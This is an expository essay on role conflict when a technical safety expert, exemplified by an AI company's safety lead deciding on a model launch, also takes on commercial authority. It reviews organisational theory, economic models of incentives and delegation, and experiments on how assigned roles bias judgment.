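# Role conflict when technical safety experts take on executive and commercial authority

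## What role conflict is and which posts produce it

Many organisations employ people trained to judge danger, such as engineers who certify that a machine is fit to run, doctors who decide whether a ward is safe, and bank officers who limit how much a trader may lose. Organisations tend to promote the good ones, and the higher post often carries a second duty, such as bringing in revenue or keeping a schedule. Since the 1950s, psychologists and sociologists have studied people who face incompatible demands at work, mostly under the name "role conflict".

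Suppose a company that develops AI models plans to release a new one on 1 March. The head of its safety team thinks the model needs six more weeks of testing, because two early results look odd and her testers have not finished checking whether it can help a novice break into computer networks. A year ago she would have put this in a memo and someone else would have decided. Since then the chief executive has promoted her, and she is now responsible for the launch date as well. The promotion does not change how much testing the model needs, but a delay would now count as her own failure.

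The usual definition of role conflict goes back to a 1964 study of stress in organisations by Robert Kahn and four colleagues at the University of Michigan. They treated an organisation as a web of posts. The people who depend on a post-holder's work (the boss, the boss's boss, subordinates, colleagues down the line) each press expectations on the holder. In this tradition, role conflict occurs when meeting one set of expectations attached to a person's job makes it harder to meet another. Some theorists wanted a stricter test. The sociologist Talcott Parsons, whom Bruck quotes in *Organizational Role Behaviour* (1970), a review of the early literature, spoke of role conflict only where nobody could realistically satisfy both sides in full. By that standard the safety lead might have no conflict, since she could hire more testers and perhaps still make the date. By Kahn's she has one as soon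 as a day of testing delays the schedule by a day. Kahn's test suits safety work better, because disputes there are usually about how much of it to do.

### Four types, one decision

Kahn's group sorted role conflict into four types, and the six-week decision can produce all of them.

The simplest form of role conflict needs only one other person. The chief executive tells the safety lead to complete the whole test plan and, in the same meeting, tells her that the March date is fixed. Kahn calls this intra-sender conflict because a single "sender" makes both demands. Bruck gives the example of a supervisor who orders a worker to get material that is unavailable through the normal channels and forbids any other route.

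More often the demands come from different people, which is called inter-sender conflict. For example, the head of sales has promised customers a March release, while the researcher who runs the tests expects his boss to defend the tests. Either demand would be reasonable on its own. The stock examples are the factory foreman, caught between management and the shop floor, and the industrial scientist, whose employer and fellow scientists want different things.

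Inter-role conflict arises when one person holds two roles that clash. Allen (2012), in *Work Family Interface*, credits Kahn's group with the term, which researchers on work and family life later took up. Earlier studies had examined this conflict within a single job, among military chaplains, who are both officers and clergymen, and clinical researchers who are also their subjects' therapists. According to Bruck's summary, the psychologist Roger Brown set two conditions for inter-role conflict: the same person must hold both roles at once, and the roles must carry opposed instructions about the same behaviour. A safety lead who is also responsible for meeting a launch date can face such conflict, because both roles bear on whether she delays the launch. If her second role were managing the company's office leases, there would be very little conflict between the two.

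The last type is person-role conflict, in which the job requires something that goes against the person's own professional judgment or values. The standard example is an executive whose colleagues press him to fix prices against his own code of ethics. The safety lead faces this conflict if her employer expects her to approve a launch on evidence that she, as a specialist, considers inadequate.

The boundaries between the types are not sharp. Bruck thought that one common illustration of person-role conflict was a clash between two roles, since a person's ethics can count as a position too. The types are still worth distinguishing because they need different remedies. A chief executive who issues contradictory orders can withdraw one. If sales and testing disagree, someone above both can rank their demands. If two roles clash, the company can give one to someone else. These remedies are not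 enough for person-role conflict, in which the safety lead's own opinion that the tests are inadequate conflicts with what her role requires. The company can change what it expects of her, or she can refuse, resign, sign against her judgment, or come to think that the tests were adequate.

Promotion can also leave the disagreement unrecorded. When she was an adviser, she and someone else disagreed over the six weeks, and disagreements between people tend to produce memos, meetings and witnesses. Once she holds both duties, she can settle the same question entirely in her own head.

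### Two neighbouring problems

Role ambiguity is a lack of information about one's job. QIC-WD's *Role Stress*, a research summary, describes employees who are unsure what their responsibilities are, how others expect them to behave and what counts as success. The safety lead has this problem if nobody has told her whether she may postpone a launch or only recommend it, or how many failed tests are too many. In pure role conflict, she knows what everyone wants but cannot give it to all of them. Role conflict can also lead to ambiguity. *Decision-Making Model for Addressing Role Conflict for Psychology Trainees* notes that competing expectations may leave people unclear about their role.

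A financial conflict of interest is a different matter again. It arises when other people rely on someone's judgment and that person stands to gain money by judging one way. Suppose the safety lead owns shares that will rise if the March launch goes well. Take the shares away, put her on a flat salary, and the role conflict is still there, because she still has a date to meet and colleagues who have planned around it. It also works the other way round. An adviser with no responsibility for the launch and a large shareholding has a conflict of interest and perhaps no role conflict whatever. (This is not an exotic case. Technology companies commonly pay staff partly in shares.)

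Role conflict and self-interest are hard to separate in practice, because a boss's demand has force both through the working relationship and through the boss's control of rewards. To separate them, Grover and Hui (1994), in *The Influence of Role Conflict and Self-interest on Lying in Organizations*, wrote scenarios about a student with a part-time job. They independently varied whether his shift overlapped with a class discussion (role conflict) and whether attendance was worth 5% of his final grade (self-interest). They were studying lying, which the theory treats as one way out of role conflict. A person does what one side wants and tells the other side that its demand has been met too, as a safety lead would by dropping a third of the test plan and reporting it complete.

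A new executive post often combines role conflict, conflict of interest and role ambiguity. The company gives the post two duties, ties a bonus to the launch, and never writes down which duty takes priority. The ambiguity makes the other two problems worse. If nobody has fixed how much testing is enough, four weeks is about as defensible as six, and the safety lead can choose the figure that suits her schedule or her bonus without saying anything she knows to be false.

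### Advisers, combined posts and separate control

Researchers call people like her hybrid managers, meaning members of a profession, such as doctors or engineers, who also manage people, money or output. *Hybrid Managers in Higher Education*, which is about heads of university departments, distinguishes them from ordinary middle managers by the strong professional identity they bring to the job. Much of this literature concerns time and identity more than danger. Wiedman (2023), in *Navigating role conflict*, describes running a hospital's therapy department while treating 20 or more patients a day. When the chief executive offered to hire another therapist so that he could spend more time on his staff, he agreed with her reasoning but hated the idea, because seeing fewer patients made him feel like less of a physical therapist. Even so, an extra therapist could relieve much of his role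 conflict. The safety lead's is harder to relieve because her two duties bear on the same decision. Gilbert, Dextras-Gauthier and colleagues (2019), in *Organizational constraints as root causes of role conflict*, look for the causes in the organisation around the physician-managers they interviewed. The way a company designs the post matters for the safety lead too.

A company can design it in three basic ways.

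In an *adviser post*, the holder gives a safety judgment that someone else may accept or overrule. The adviser can recommend a six-week delay without being responsible for its financial cost, but the launch may still go ahead in March.

In a *combined post*, the holder is responsible for safety and also for commercial results or delivery. She can order the six-week delay herself and knows better than any adviser how it will affect the business, but she also has to explain the missed date.

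In a *separate control post*, the holder has authority over safety but no responsibility for commercial results or delivery. He can delay a launch without damaging his own record, but he sees less of the work and has little reason to ask whether a shorter delay would be enough. Other engineers may also start to leave safety to him, a worry two respondents raised in *Safety Practice and its Practitioners* (2018), a survey of safety practitioners.

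A post's title may not show whether the holder will face role conflict. That depends largely on the reporting line, meaning who appoints, pays, assesses and can remove the holder. For example, a company might give a separate control post to a colleague of the safety lead but let the executive in charge of the launch decide that colleague's bonus and next job. The colleague would have no commercial duty on paper, but he would still have a reason to avoid annoying the executive.

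### Four occupations

These designs turn up in industries that have little else in common.

A chief risk officer is the executive responsible for measuring and limiting a firm's risks, especially in banks and insurers. The officer proposes how much the firm should be prepared to lose, and the board approves the figure. The officer then turns it into limits for each trading desk or line of insurance, and objects when someone wants to exceed them. In large banks the officer usually reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. This can produce inter-sender conflict, because the chief executive and the committee may want different things from the officer.

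A medical director is the senior doctor with executive responsibility for medical matters in a hospital or health organisation. Medical directors typically decide whether a surgeon who has attracted complaints may go on operating, and whether a new service has enough trained staff to open. They normally report to the chief executive and often sit on the board, where they share responsibility for the budget. Most also remain licensed doctors, so they answer to a professional regulator outside the hospital as well.

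Many safety engineers only advise, but others hold sign-off, meaning that a launch, release or transaction may not go ahead without their formal approval. These engineers decide whether the evidence shows that a design or a particular machine meets its safety requirements. If it does not, an aircraft, for example, stays on the ground. Some report to the manager of the project they are approving, and others to a separate engineering or safety department. This difference matters in several accident inquiries, including the one into the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

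The safety lead of an AI company has the newest and least settled of these jobs. She decides, or helps decide, which tests a model must go through, whether the results are good enough, and what protections the company needs before release. She may report to the chief executive, a head of research, or a committee that includes both, and companies have often changed these arrangements. No professional body licenses her or can bar her from practising.

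Role conflict matters most at frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies usually have a safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards and who decides. For example, a framework might require certain filters and security measures before the company releases a model that can give real help to someone building a biological weapon. Staff test the model, compare the results with the threshold, and report their conclusion to whoever can approve the release.

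A good framework can reduce much of the safety lead's role ambiguity by specifying the tests and who signs. It does less about her role conflict, because somebody still has to judge whether two odd results are noise or a warning, and a written threshold cannot settle that. The company also writes the framework and can amend it, sometimes on the safety lead's own advice.

### What a launch in March would mean

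If the model is released on the first of March, an outsider who knows only that the safety lead had the authority to stop it cannot tell why she didn't. She may still have thought the six weeks were necessary and signed anyway. She may have learned something as an executive that she could not see as an adviser, for instance that a limited release to a few customers would answer her questions faster than more laboratory tests, in which case the new post improved her judgment. Or pressure to meet the date may have gradually led her to see the odd results as normal.

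The last possibility complicates the definition of role conflict. According to Bruck, the sociologist Neal Gross and his colleagues held that role conflict exists only if the person perceives the expectations as incompatible. On that view, a safety lead who has persuaded herself that they are compatible no longer has a role conflict, and she would sincerely say so if asked. It is better to count her situation as role conflict whether or not she notices it, as the definition above does. But most research relies on asking people. *A Meta-analysis and Conceptual Critique of Research on Role Ambiguity* (Jackson and Schuler, 1985) cites a count in which about 85% of studies used the same set of questionnaire scales from 1970. Questionnaires identify people who feel torn more easily than people who have stopped feeling that way.

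So we need evidence of what experts with authority conclude from the same facts with and without the second duty, as well as whether they are under strain or have the power to say no. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether giving a company's safety expert authority over the launch lets her judgment prevail or changes it.

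## Theories of combining safety and commercial authority

Economists have studied parts of this problem since the early 1980s, usually with salespeople, lawyers or ministers in mind. They build simple models by assuming what each person knows and wants and how the employer pays, then working out what everyone will do. Three of these models are relevant to whether the safety lead should also be responsible for the launch date, and their conclusions conflict.

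### Bonuses and work that nobody can measure

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) discuss the dispute over paying schoolteachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to concentrate on the basic skills that were tested and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which were not. The same model applies to the safety lead, with launches in place of test scores and safety in place of creative thinking.

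The model assumes that an employee divides her attention among several tasks and cares only about how much she works in total. Up to some limit, say 40 hours a week, she works without extra pay. Her employer can add a bonus proportional to measured performance. Here the company can measure launches but not safety work, and a launch without safety work is worth nothing to the company.

A safety expert who also manages a product launch and earns a flat salary does not mind how she divides her 40 hours. If the company asks for 25 hours on safety and 15 on the launch, she will divide them that way. If it adds a small bonus for launching on time, only hours on the launch raise her pay, so she moves all 40 to the launch. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best bonus under these assumptions is zero, even for an employee who does not mind risky pay.

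Few safety experts would drop testing altogether for a bonus. In a milder version of the model, the employee does some of the unmeasured work of her own accord. If we ignore risk, the best bonus for an hour of launch work is then:

value of the launch hour − (value of a safety hour × safety hours displaced)

Suppose an extra hour on the launch is worth $300 to the company and an hour of safety work is worth $500. If each launch hour displaces 12 minutes of safety work, the best bonus is $200 per launch hour. If it displaces 36 minutes, the best bonus is zero, and if it displaces more, each launch hour should reduce the executive's pay. If the two kinds of work help each other, as when automated tests also speed up the release, the best bonus is more than $300.

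This is an argument against paying launch bonuses to an executive who holds both safety and commercial authority, more than against combining the two roles. A flat salary would solve the problem if pay were her only reward. But if the company mostly promotes people who ship on time, she would still have a personal incentive to launch on schedule.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider splitting the work between two equally able people. The employer does best to make only one person responsible for each task, and to give one of them the tasks that are hardest to measure and the other the tasks that are easiest to measure. The person with the easily measured tasks gets strong bonuses, and the other gets weaker bonuses and a somewhat lighter workload. For the AI company, this would mean a launch manager with a large bonus and a safety lead with a small bonus or none.

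The evidence for the model comes from commerce. Studies of electronics firms found that difficulty in measuring individual sales best predicted whether a firm employed its own salespeople or used independent agents. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales revenue after royalties, while managers of near-identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus based on sales or profit. Both patterns fit the model, but neither involves people whose job is to stop sales.

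Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that an employer cannot always separate quality from output. At an AI company, for example, the engineers who train a model also build in many of its safeguards. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also covers effort but not authority. A separate safety lead could do excellent testing for 40 hours a week and still have no effect on the launch.

### One investigator or two advocates

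Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, argue that it is cheaper to motivate two partisans to search for evidence before a decision than to motivate one impartial investigator. This is a reason, apart from fairness, for courts not to ask one lawyer to investigate both sides of a case. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, restate and extend the model.

Suppose the company has three options for its new model: a full release, a postponement, or a limited release to a few customers. There are two possible searches, one for evidence that a full release would be safe and one for evidence that it would be dangerous. Each search requires effort K and succeeds with probability x, independently of the other. The company releases the model fully if only the safety evidence turns up, postpones if only the danger evidence turns up, and chooses the limited release if both or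 neither turn up.

Pay can depend only on the decision. The reasoning is that a court can check whether a company postponed a launch but not whether a test result was really alarming, so only a contract about the postponement is enforceable. Pay also cannot fall below zero.

With two advocates, the danger advocate earns a reward w if the company postpones. For that, she must find her evidence, which has probability x, and the other advocate must fail to find any, which has probability 1 − x. She has no chance of the reward without searching, so she searches if x(1 − x)w is at least K. The smallest sufficient reward is therefore K/[x(1 − x)]. She collects it with probability x(1 − x), so her expected pay is K. The same is true of the other advocate, so their total expected pay is 2K.

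Now give both searches to one person, who earns w if the company chooses either a full release or a postponement. (Paying her for a limited release would not help, because she gets that outcome for certain by doing nothing.) If she searches on one side only, she moves the decision with probability x. If she searches on both, she moves it only when exactly one search succeeds, which has probability 2x(1 − x). The second search therefore raises her chance of a reward by:

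2x(1 − x) − x = x(1 − 2x)

This gain times w must cover the second K, so w must be at least K/[x(1 − 2x)]. The expected cost is this minimum times the probability that she collects it, which equals 2K(1 − x)/(1 − 2x).

With x = 0.25 and K = 1, each advocate needs a reward of 5.33 and collects it 18.75% of the time, so the pair cost 2. The single investigator has a 25% chance of moving the decision after one search and 37.5% after two. Her second search adds only 12.5 points, so the reward has to be 8, and she costs 3 on average. The gap widens as the searches get better:

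| Chance that a search succeeds | Expected pay, two advocates | Expected pay, one investigator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.40 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.50 | 2 | No reward is enough |

If each search has a one-half chance of finding evidence, the second is as likely to cancel the first finding as to supply a missing one. If the chance is higher, the second search lowers the investigator's chance of a reward. Someone who sees only the decision cannot tell an investigator who found strong evidence on both sides from one who did nothing. A safety lead in a combined post has the same problem. If she finds equally good reasons to wait and to go ahead, the plan does not change, even though she has done twice the work.

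The argument weakens where a company can pay for evidence directly. Software companies do this when they pay outsiders for each security flaw they report, because a flaw that someone can reproduce is easy to verify. A contract that pays for reports such as "two early results look odd" is much harder to write. *Partisan Advocates*, an article in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, extends the model to pay that depends on the information provided, and still finds partisans cheaper to hire than impartial agents, especially in an advocacy system. That favours a safety lead who already cares about danger over a neutral one.

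The timing of the advocates' searches also affects what the company must pay them. Beniers and colleagues let the advocates search over two periods. If the launch advocate finds strong evidence early, the danger advocate can no longer win a postponement. She can at best pull the decision back to a limited release, so the company must reward her for that too, and it then sometimes pays her for doing nothing. If the advocates take turns instead, the company can avoid this overpayment by setting the second one's reward after seeing what the first has found. European governments often prepare budgets this way, with spending ministries arguing for money first and the finance ministry then looking for cuts. A product team that makes its case before a safety review follows the same order. However, taking turns makes the process longer or leaves less time for each search.

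### Who would be the judge?

The advocates model depends on a decision maker who wants the right answer and responds equally to evidence from both sides. In a court this is the judge, but it is less clear who would fill the role in a company.

The chief executive is the obvious person to settle disputes between safety and sales, but may have promised customers a release date and often owns a lot of shares. The board is further removed from these pressures, but directors meet only a few times a year and work from summaries that management prepares, so they are poorly placed to judge unusual test results. A committee made up of the head of sales and the head of safety has no neutral member. In industries where a regulator has to approve the product, the regulator comes closest to being neutral, but it knows less about the product than the company does.

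A biased judge also discourages the search for evidence. Suppose the chief executive dismisses half of the danger findings that ought to postpone a launch. With x = 0.25, the danger advocate's chance of winning falls from 18.75% to about 9.4%. Her reward of 5.33 for winning is now worth only 0.5 on average, while the search still costs her 1, so she stops looking, and the chief executive can then truthfully say that nobody has brought him any evidence of danger.

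*Financial Risk Management* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2009), a paper on when independent risk management fails, describes a related problem at banks before the 2008 financial crisis. Traders were in effect selling insurance against rare events, for example by promising to pay out if a borrower defaulted. The risk managers were supposed to stop the bank from treating all the premiums as income and make sure it set aside enough capital for the eventual losses, but they failed to do so.

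When losses are rare, the person who objects usually looks wrong. Suppose each launch carries a 2% chance of serious harm, and the safety lead objects to ten in a row. If the chief executive overrules her every time, there is an 82% chance that none of the launches causes serious harm. Her objections then look like ten false alarms, even though her estimate was right. Formal independence does not protect her influence, which depends on whether the chief executive still listens to her.

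Competition adds pressure from outside the company. *Risk Management Failures* (Bouvard and Lee, 2016) models trading firms that race each other to an opportunity. In the model, racing makes risk management cost more, and each firm that drops it speeds up the race for the others. All the firms can end up abandoning it, even though they would be better off if they all kept it. Similarly, if a rival announces a February release, six weeks of testing becomes more expensive for the AI company, no matter who has the authority to order it.

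### Letting the expert decide

The best-known economic argument for giving experts authority starts from the weakness of advice. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied an informed sender who advises a decision maker with somewhat different preferences. The sender can say anything without penalty, and the decision maker cannot check it. In the usual teaching example, found in lecture notes from Columbia University, the truth is uniformly distributed and losses grow with the square of the error.

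Suppose the new model needs between zero and ten more weeks of testing, and the chief executive considers every length equally likely. The safety lead knows how many weeks it needs. The chief executive wants exactly that much testing, but the safety lead wants one week more. On a scale where ten weeks equal 1, the safety lead's bias is b = 0.1.

If he took her figures literally, she would add a week to each. He would see this coming and subtract a week, and then she would add two. An exact figure from her is therefore worthless. What survives, as Crawford and Sobel showed, is a coarse report of which range the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in a *Corrigendum*, found errors in the proof and repaired it. The theorem stands.)

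With these numbers, she can credibly distinguish at most two ranges, "up to three weeks" and "more than three weeks". He orders the middle of whichever range she reports, 1.5 weeks for the first and 6.5 for the second. If the true figure is exactly three weeks, she would like four, which is 2.5 weeks from either order, so she has no preference between the two reports. She prefers the shorter order when the true figure is below three weeks and the longer one when it is above, so he can believe her.

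The expected loss from a range is its width cubed, divided by 12. For ranges of 0.3 and 0.7, the total expected loss is (0.027 + 0.343)/12, or about 0.031. If he lets her decide, she orders one week too many every time, and the loss is 0.1², or 0.01. Letting her decide therefore reduces the typical error from about 1.75 weeks to 1 week.

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed more generally that delegation is better than advice unless the conflict of preferences is large compared with the decision maker's uncertainty. In the testing example, delegation is better until her bias reaches about 2.9 weeks. Beyond that, the chief executive does better to ignore her and order five weeks every time.

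That comparison assumes that her bias is the same in both posts. Suppose instead that her bias is 0.1 as an adviser but changes once she is responsible for the launch. The loss is 0.031 if she only advises. If she makes the decision herself, the loss is the square of her new bias, which is larger than 0.031 when that bias exceeds about 0.176 in either direction. In that case, the company would do better to keep her as an adviser.

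She starts out one week too cautious by the company's standard, so pressure to launch first brings her closer to what the chief executive wants. Cutting exactly one week from the testing she would order would remove her error. The company regrets promoting her only after the pressure has cut about 2.75 weeks.

But these losses are all measured against what the chief executive wants. If the model could harm people outside the company, the extra week of testing she wanted may be the right amount for the public. If so, her "bias" was correct, and an office that removes it makes the decision less safe, even though the change appears as an improvement in the calculation. By the public's standard, promoting her gives a perfect result if the office doesn't change her, and the gain disappears once the office has cut about two weeks from the testing she would choose.

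Dessein found that a decision maker who delegates but keeps a veto usually does worse than one who delegates fully, unless their interests and the delegate's are in extreme conflict. This counts against a common compromise in which the safety lead makes the launch decision but the chief executive can reverse it.

The other result, reported in *Informational control and organizational design*, is that the ranking reverses in favour of advisers if the decision maker can limit how precise the expert's information is. In the testing example, suppose the tests show the expert only which two-week band the truth lies in. Inflating her report by one band would overshoot what she wants by as much as the truth undershoots it, so she has no reason to lie. Her honest advice leaves a loss of about 0.003, which is lower than under delegation. A company could try this by having testers report in broad grades.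 However, the calculation leaves out anything a safety expert might learn from the details, such as why two results look odd.

### Expert leadership

Management researchers have made a broader case for putting experts in charge. Amanda Goodall, on her page at Bayes Business School, describes the "theory of expert leadership" that she developed with Agnes Bäker. According to the theory, organisations do better under leaders who deeply understand the core business, and general management skill alone is not enough. Such leaders have credibility with their staff and set higher standards, for instance in hiring. Goodall cites support from settings as different as hospitals and Formula 1 racing.

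In this theory, knowledge improves the leader's decisions directly. A safety lead who runs the launch could tell the important remaining tests from the routine ones, and her engineers might bring her bad news earlier because she would understand it. The economic models mostly omit these effects. In the delegation model, for example, she knows the right number of weeks whichever post she holds, and only has to decide how to use that knowledge.

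The theory is difficult to apply because expertise in the "core business" does not always include expertise in safety. In a hospital, the doctors who treat patients also best understand the dangers of treatment, so one person can be an expert in both. In a bank, the core business is lending and trading, and the chief risk officer specializes in limiting them. At a frontier AI company, the core business is building capable models. The theory clearly supports putting an AI researcher in charge of such a company, but it gives much less guidance on whether that researcher should come from the safety team.

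### Where the predictions differ

Suppose the AI company promotes its safety lead, gives her the launch decision and keeps her on a flat salary. Dessein's model implies that decisions should improve, because she no longer has to reduce what she knows to advice that the chief executive will believe. Expert-leadership theory also implies better decisions. The advocates model, by contrast, implies that she would gather less evidence, since a thorough search on both sides often changes nothing and earns her nothing. Researchers could test that prediction by counting the serious findings, for and against release, recorded before and after such promotions.

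If a company adds a launch bonus, Holmstrom and Milgrom would expect testing to suffer, especially the parts that nobody can measure. Dewatripont and Tirole would see no problem with strong rewards for one side if somebody else has equally strong rewards for the other and a neutral person decides. Both models could be right if launch bonuses do little harm in companies with a powerful separate safety post and a lot of harm in companies that combine the safety and commercial posts.

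The theories also differ on which expert to promote. The delegation model implies that the company should give the most authority to the safety expert whose preferences are closest to its own. But that expert would make a poor advocate, because she has little desire to fight for a postponement. The company may therefore do better to keep the most stubborn person on the safety team as an adviser than to give that person a combined post.

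All three economic models assume that the post does not change how the safety lead reads evidence. She may test less, search less or report vaguely, but she always draws the right conclusion from the results she has. The office bias of 0.175 changed what she wants, but she still knew the right number of weeks. If responsibility for the date makes the two odd results look like noise to her, neither a flat salary nor full authority would correct the mistake.

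## Experiments on how an assigned role changes judgment

If safety leads who run launches approved more of them than safety leads who only advise, the role might have changed their judgment, or companies might prefer to promote people who already worry less. In Scientific American's *Banking Culture Primes People to Cheat*, the economist Michel Maréchal describes the same problem with banks, where the culture may make employees dishonest or dishonest people may choose to work there. Experimenters separate the two explanations by assigning roles at random. If similar people read the same facts and those given a different role reach a different conclusion, the role is responsible.

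That still leaves open how the role had this effect. The safety lead may be knowingly approving the March launch against her own judgment, or she may have sincerely come to see the two odd results as noise. Fines can deter her in the first case, but in the second she believes she is telling the truth and sees nothing to correct. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them, an account they call "moral seduction". Most experiments on roles cannot distinguish knowing compromise from a sincere change of belief, though a few can.

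### A board with a dangerous drug

In *Social Irresponsibility in Management*, Armstrong (1977) asked groups of management students and executives to play the board of Upjohn, a real drug company, at an emergency meeting in 1969. Upjohn's antibiotic Panalba supplied 12% of its gross income in the United States. Scientists estimated that the drug caused 14 to 22 unnecessary deaths a year, and competitors sold drugs that worked as well, cost about the same and had no serious side effects. The regulator was about to ban Panalba. Each group had 45 minutes to choose among five options, which ranged from recalling the drug at once to selling it as hard as possible while using lawyers and politicians to block the ban.

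None of the 57 groups that played the ordinary version recalled the drug. In 79% of them, the board chose to fight the ban, as Upjohn had done, and the rest chose a middle option that kept at least some Panalba on sale. Armstrong also described the case to 71 faculty members, managers and students without assigning them a role. Of these, 97% called Upjohn's decision irresponsible, and only 2% said they would have made it themselves as chairman.

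He then changed the board's instructions or its members:

| Version of the board | Groups | Fought the ban | Recalled the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary board, no stated duty | 57 | 79% | 0% |
| Board with a stated duty to maximise profit | 41 | 76% | 0% |
| Board with a stated duty to every group the firm affects | 57 | 23% | 12% |
| Board with seats for customers, employees, suppliers and the public | 59 | 22% | 29% |

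The first two rows are nearly the same, so the players seem to have already assumed they had a duty to maximise profit. Yet when Armstrong asked some of them beforehand how they would act as managers, 76% said they would look after every group and only 21% favoured the stockholders.

The mixed board's result is hard to interpret because that version changed the members' opinions as well as their duties. On the ordinary board, three of the seven members started out in favour of Panalba, including a doctor who had prescribed it for years and seen nothing wrong. The mixed board kept the doctor but added a consumer representative who thought the evidence against the drug was fair. The third version is a cleaner test because it used the same role cards as the ordinary board plus a statement of duty, and it did about as well as the mixed board at stopping groups from fighting the ban. Players in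 the mixed and third versions also saw estimates of what each option would cost customers and employees, but those estimates did not help when Armstrong gave them to boards with no stated duty.

Armstrong found both explanations of the role's effect among the players. Some misread the information in a way that made the harm look smaller, and others said they were only following their role. Armstrong did not count how many players did each.

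### Dishonest coin tosses

In *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014) looked for deliberate dishonesty among 128 employees of a large international bank. They used coin tosses, where nobody can sincerely mistake a loss for a win. About half the employees first answered questions about their job at the bank, and the others answered questions about everyday life. Each employee then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results. A winning toss was worth about $20, but the researchers paid out only if the employee's total at least matched that of someone from an earlier trial. The employees asked about everyday life reported 51.6% wins, close to the 50% expected from a fair coin. Those asked about their job reported 58.2%.

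Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, repeated the experiment with 620 employees of a bank in the Asia-Pacific region and 148 of a bank in the Middle East. The reminder made no significant difference in either bank. For example, among Asia-Pacific employees who did not know of the earlier research, those who had thought about their job reported an average of 5.3 wins, and the others reported 5.2.

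The difference has several possible explanations. The top prize was $140 instead of $200, and in the Middle East it is unclear whether the reminder worked. The researchers tested it with word puzzles, expecting bankers with their jobs in mind to complete "_ _ o c k" as "stock", but most wrote "clock". A similar test in the Asia-Pacific bank suggested that the reminder did work there. Both banks were commercial banks, while the original was involved in trading and investment. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation*, the researchers approached 27 institutions, 14 of them investment banks, and only these two agreed. The original team replied that banks with a history of misconduct were probably the least willing to take part.

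Even so, the Asia-Pacific sample was nearly five times the size of the original, and the 2014 result is best read as a finding about one bank. It is weak evidence that a commercial role makes safety experts lie.

### Paying people to be accurate

The evidence in a safety dispute is usually ambiguous, as it is in a lawsuit, where two honest people can read the same file differently. In the 1990s the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein, with colleagues, gave pairs of students the file of a Texas case in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Before bargaining over a settlement, each privately guessed the judge's award, with a small bonus for a close guess, and said what settlement would be fair. Those playing the motorcyclist gave higher figures on both questions.

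The researchers also varied when the students learned which side they were on. When students knew before reading the file, their guesses about the judge's award were about $18,500 apart on average, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they found out only after reading it, the gap was about $7,000 and 6% failed to settle. Students who were deliberately shading their guesses could have done so equally well in both versions, so the difference suggests that much of the bias arose during reading, as it would if the students sincerely believed their guesses. A safety lead who already has a launch date when the test results arrive is in the same position as the students who knew their side first.

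Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether people can put a role aside when they have a reason to. Participants worked in groups of four, with a buyer and a seller of a company and an agent for each. The agents first advised their own side on the price. They then had to switch roles, as a manager asked an engineer to do the night before the Challenger launch. Each wrote a report, which only the experimenters would see, valuing the company as impartially as possible. Agents earned an extra $3 if their figure fell within $3 million of the value set by eight professors of accounting and finance.

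The professors valued the company at $14 million. The sellers' agents valued it at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million, so paying for accuracy had not removed the bias. The agents knew their role had affected them but badly underestimated how much. The buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuation by about $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

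Some agents received a flat fee of $9, some received a share of their side's gains, and some depended on their side for future business. The type of pay changed how readily agents endorsed their side's figure in public, but made no significant difference to their private valuations. With only 56 agents spread over three kinds of pay, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Still, the flat-fee agents favored their side in private even though they had nothing to gain from it. This is evidence against the idea, derived from Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, that a flat salary would keep a safety lead's work undistorted.

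Even if $3 was too little to make the agents try hard, they had no reason to lie in a report that only the experimenters would read, and many were willing to bet on their figures. In a second version of the experiment, 57% bet that their figures were within $1.5 million of the professors' figures, but only 25% were. Agents who knew their figures were slanted should have turned down more of those bets.

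Professional training may give some protection, but the evidence is mixed. Moore and his colleagues also gave five difficult cases to 139 auditors at one of the four largest American accounting firms. Auditors who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. By contrast, *The impact of audit reforms on objectivity during the performance of non-audit services* describes an experiment in which external auditors valued a company's inventory the same way whether they were advising its buyer or its seller. Internal auditors, who work for the company they check, favored the side they were advising.

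### Auditors who expect promotion

Internal auditors are the closest parallel to the safety lead that experimenters have studied in any number. They check their own company's accounts, controls and risks, and part of their job is to find problems that are unwelcome to its executives. Many companies also use internal audit as a training ground where promising people spend a few years before moving into management. Eller (2014), in *Can Using the Internal Audit Function as a Training Ground for Management...*, cites estimates that about half or more of publicly traded companies do this.

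An auditor who is about to take office has no commercial duty yet, but she already has a reason to get on with her future colleagues. This is enough to test whether the prospect of office affects her judgment.

Rose, Rose and Norman (2013), in *Is the objectivity of internal audit compromised when the internal audit function...*, gave 74 internal auditors a case in which management wanted to use an aggressive policy on when to count a sale as revenue. Auditors who expected to move into senior management were more likely to side with management than auditors at a company that did not use internal audit as a training ground.

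Eller studied misconduct worse than aggressive accounting. He sent internal auditors a case about Payton Landry, a senior internal auditor who finds that his company's chief financial officer has probably been inflating profits for three years by recording expenses as long-term assets. Landry is sure nobody else has noticed. In one version he is about to move into senior management, and in the other he plans to stay in internal audit. Eller also varied the size of the fraud, from 1% to 30% of net income.

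The 156 auditors in the analysis put the chance that Landry would report the fraud at 90% if he was staying and 78% if he was leaving for management. The size of the fraud made no significant difference. When it was large, the figures were 91% and 76%.

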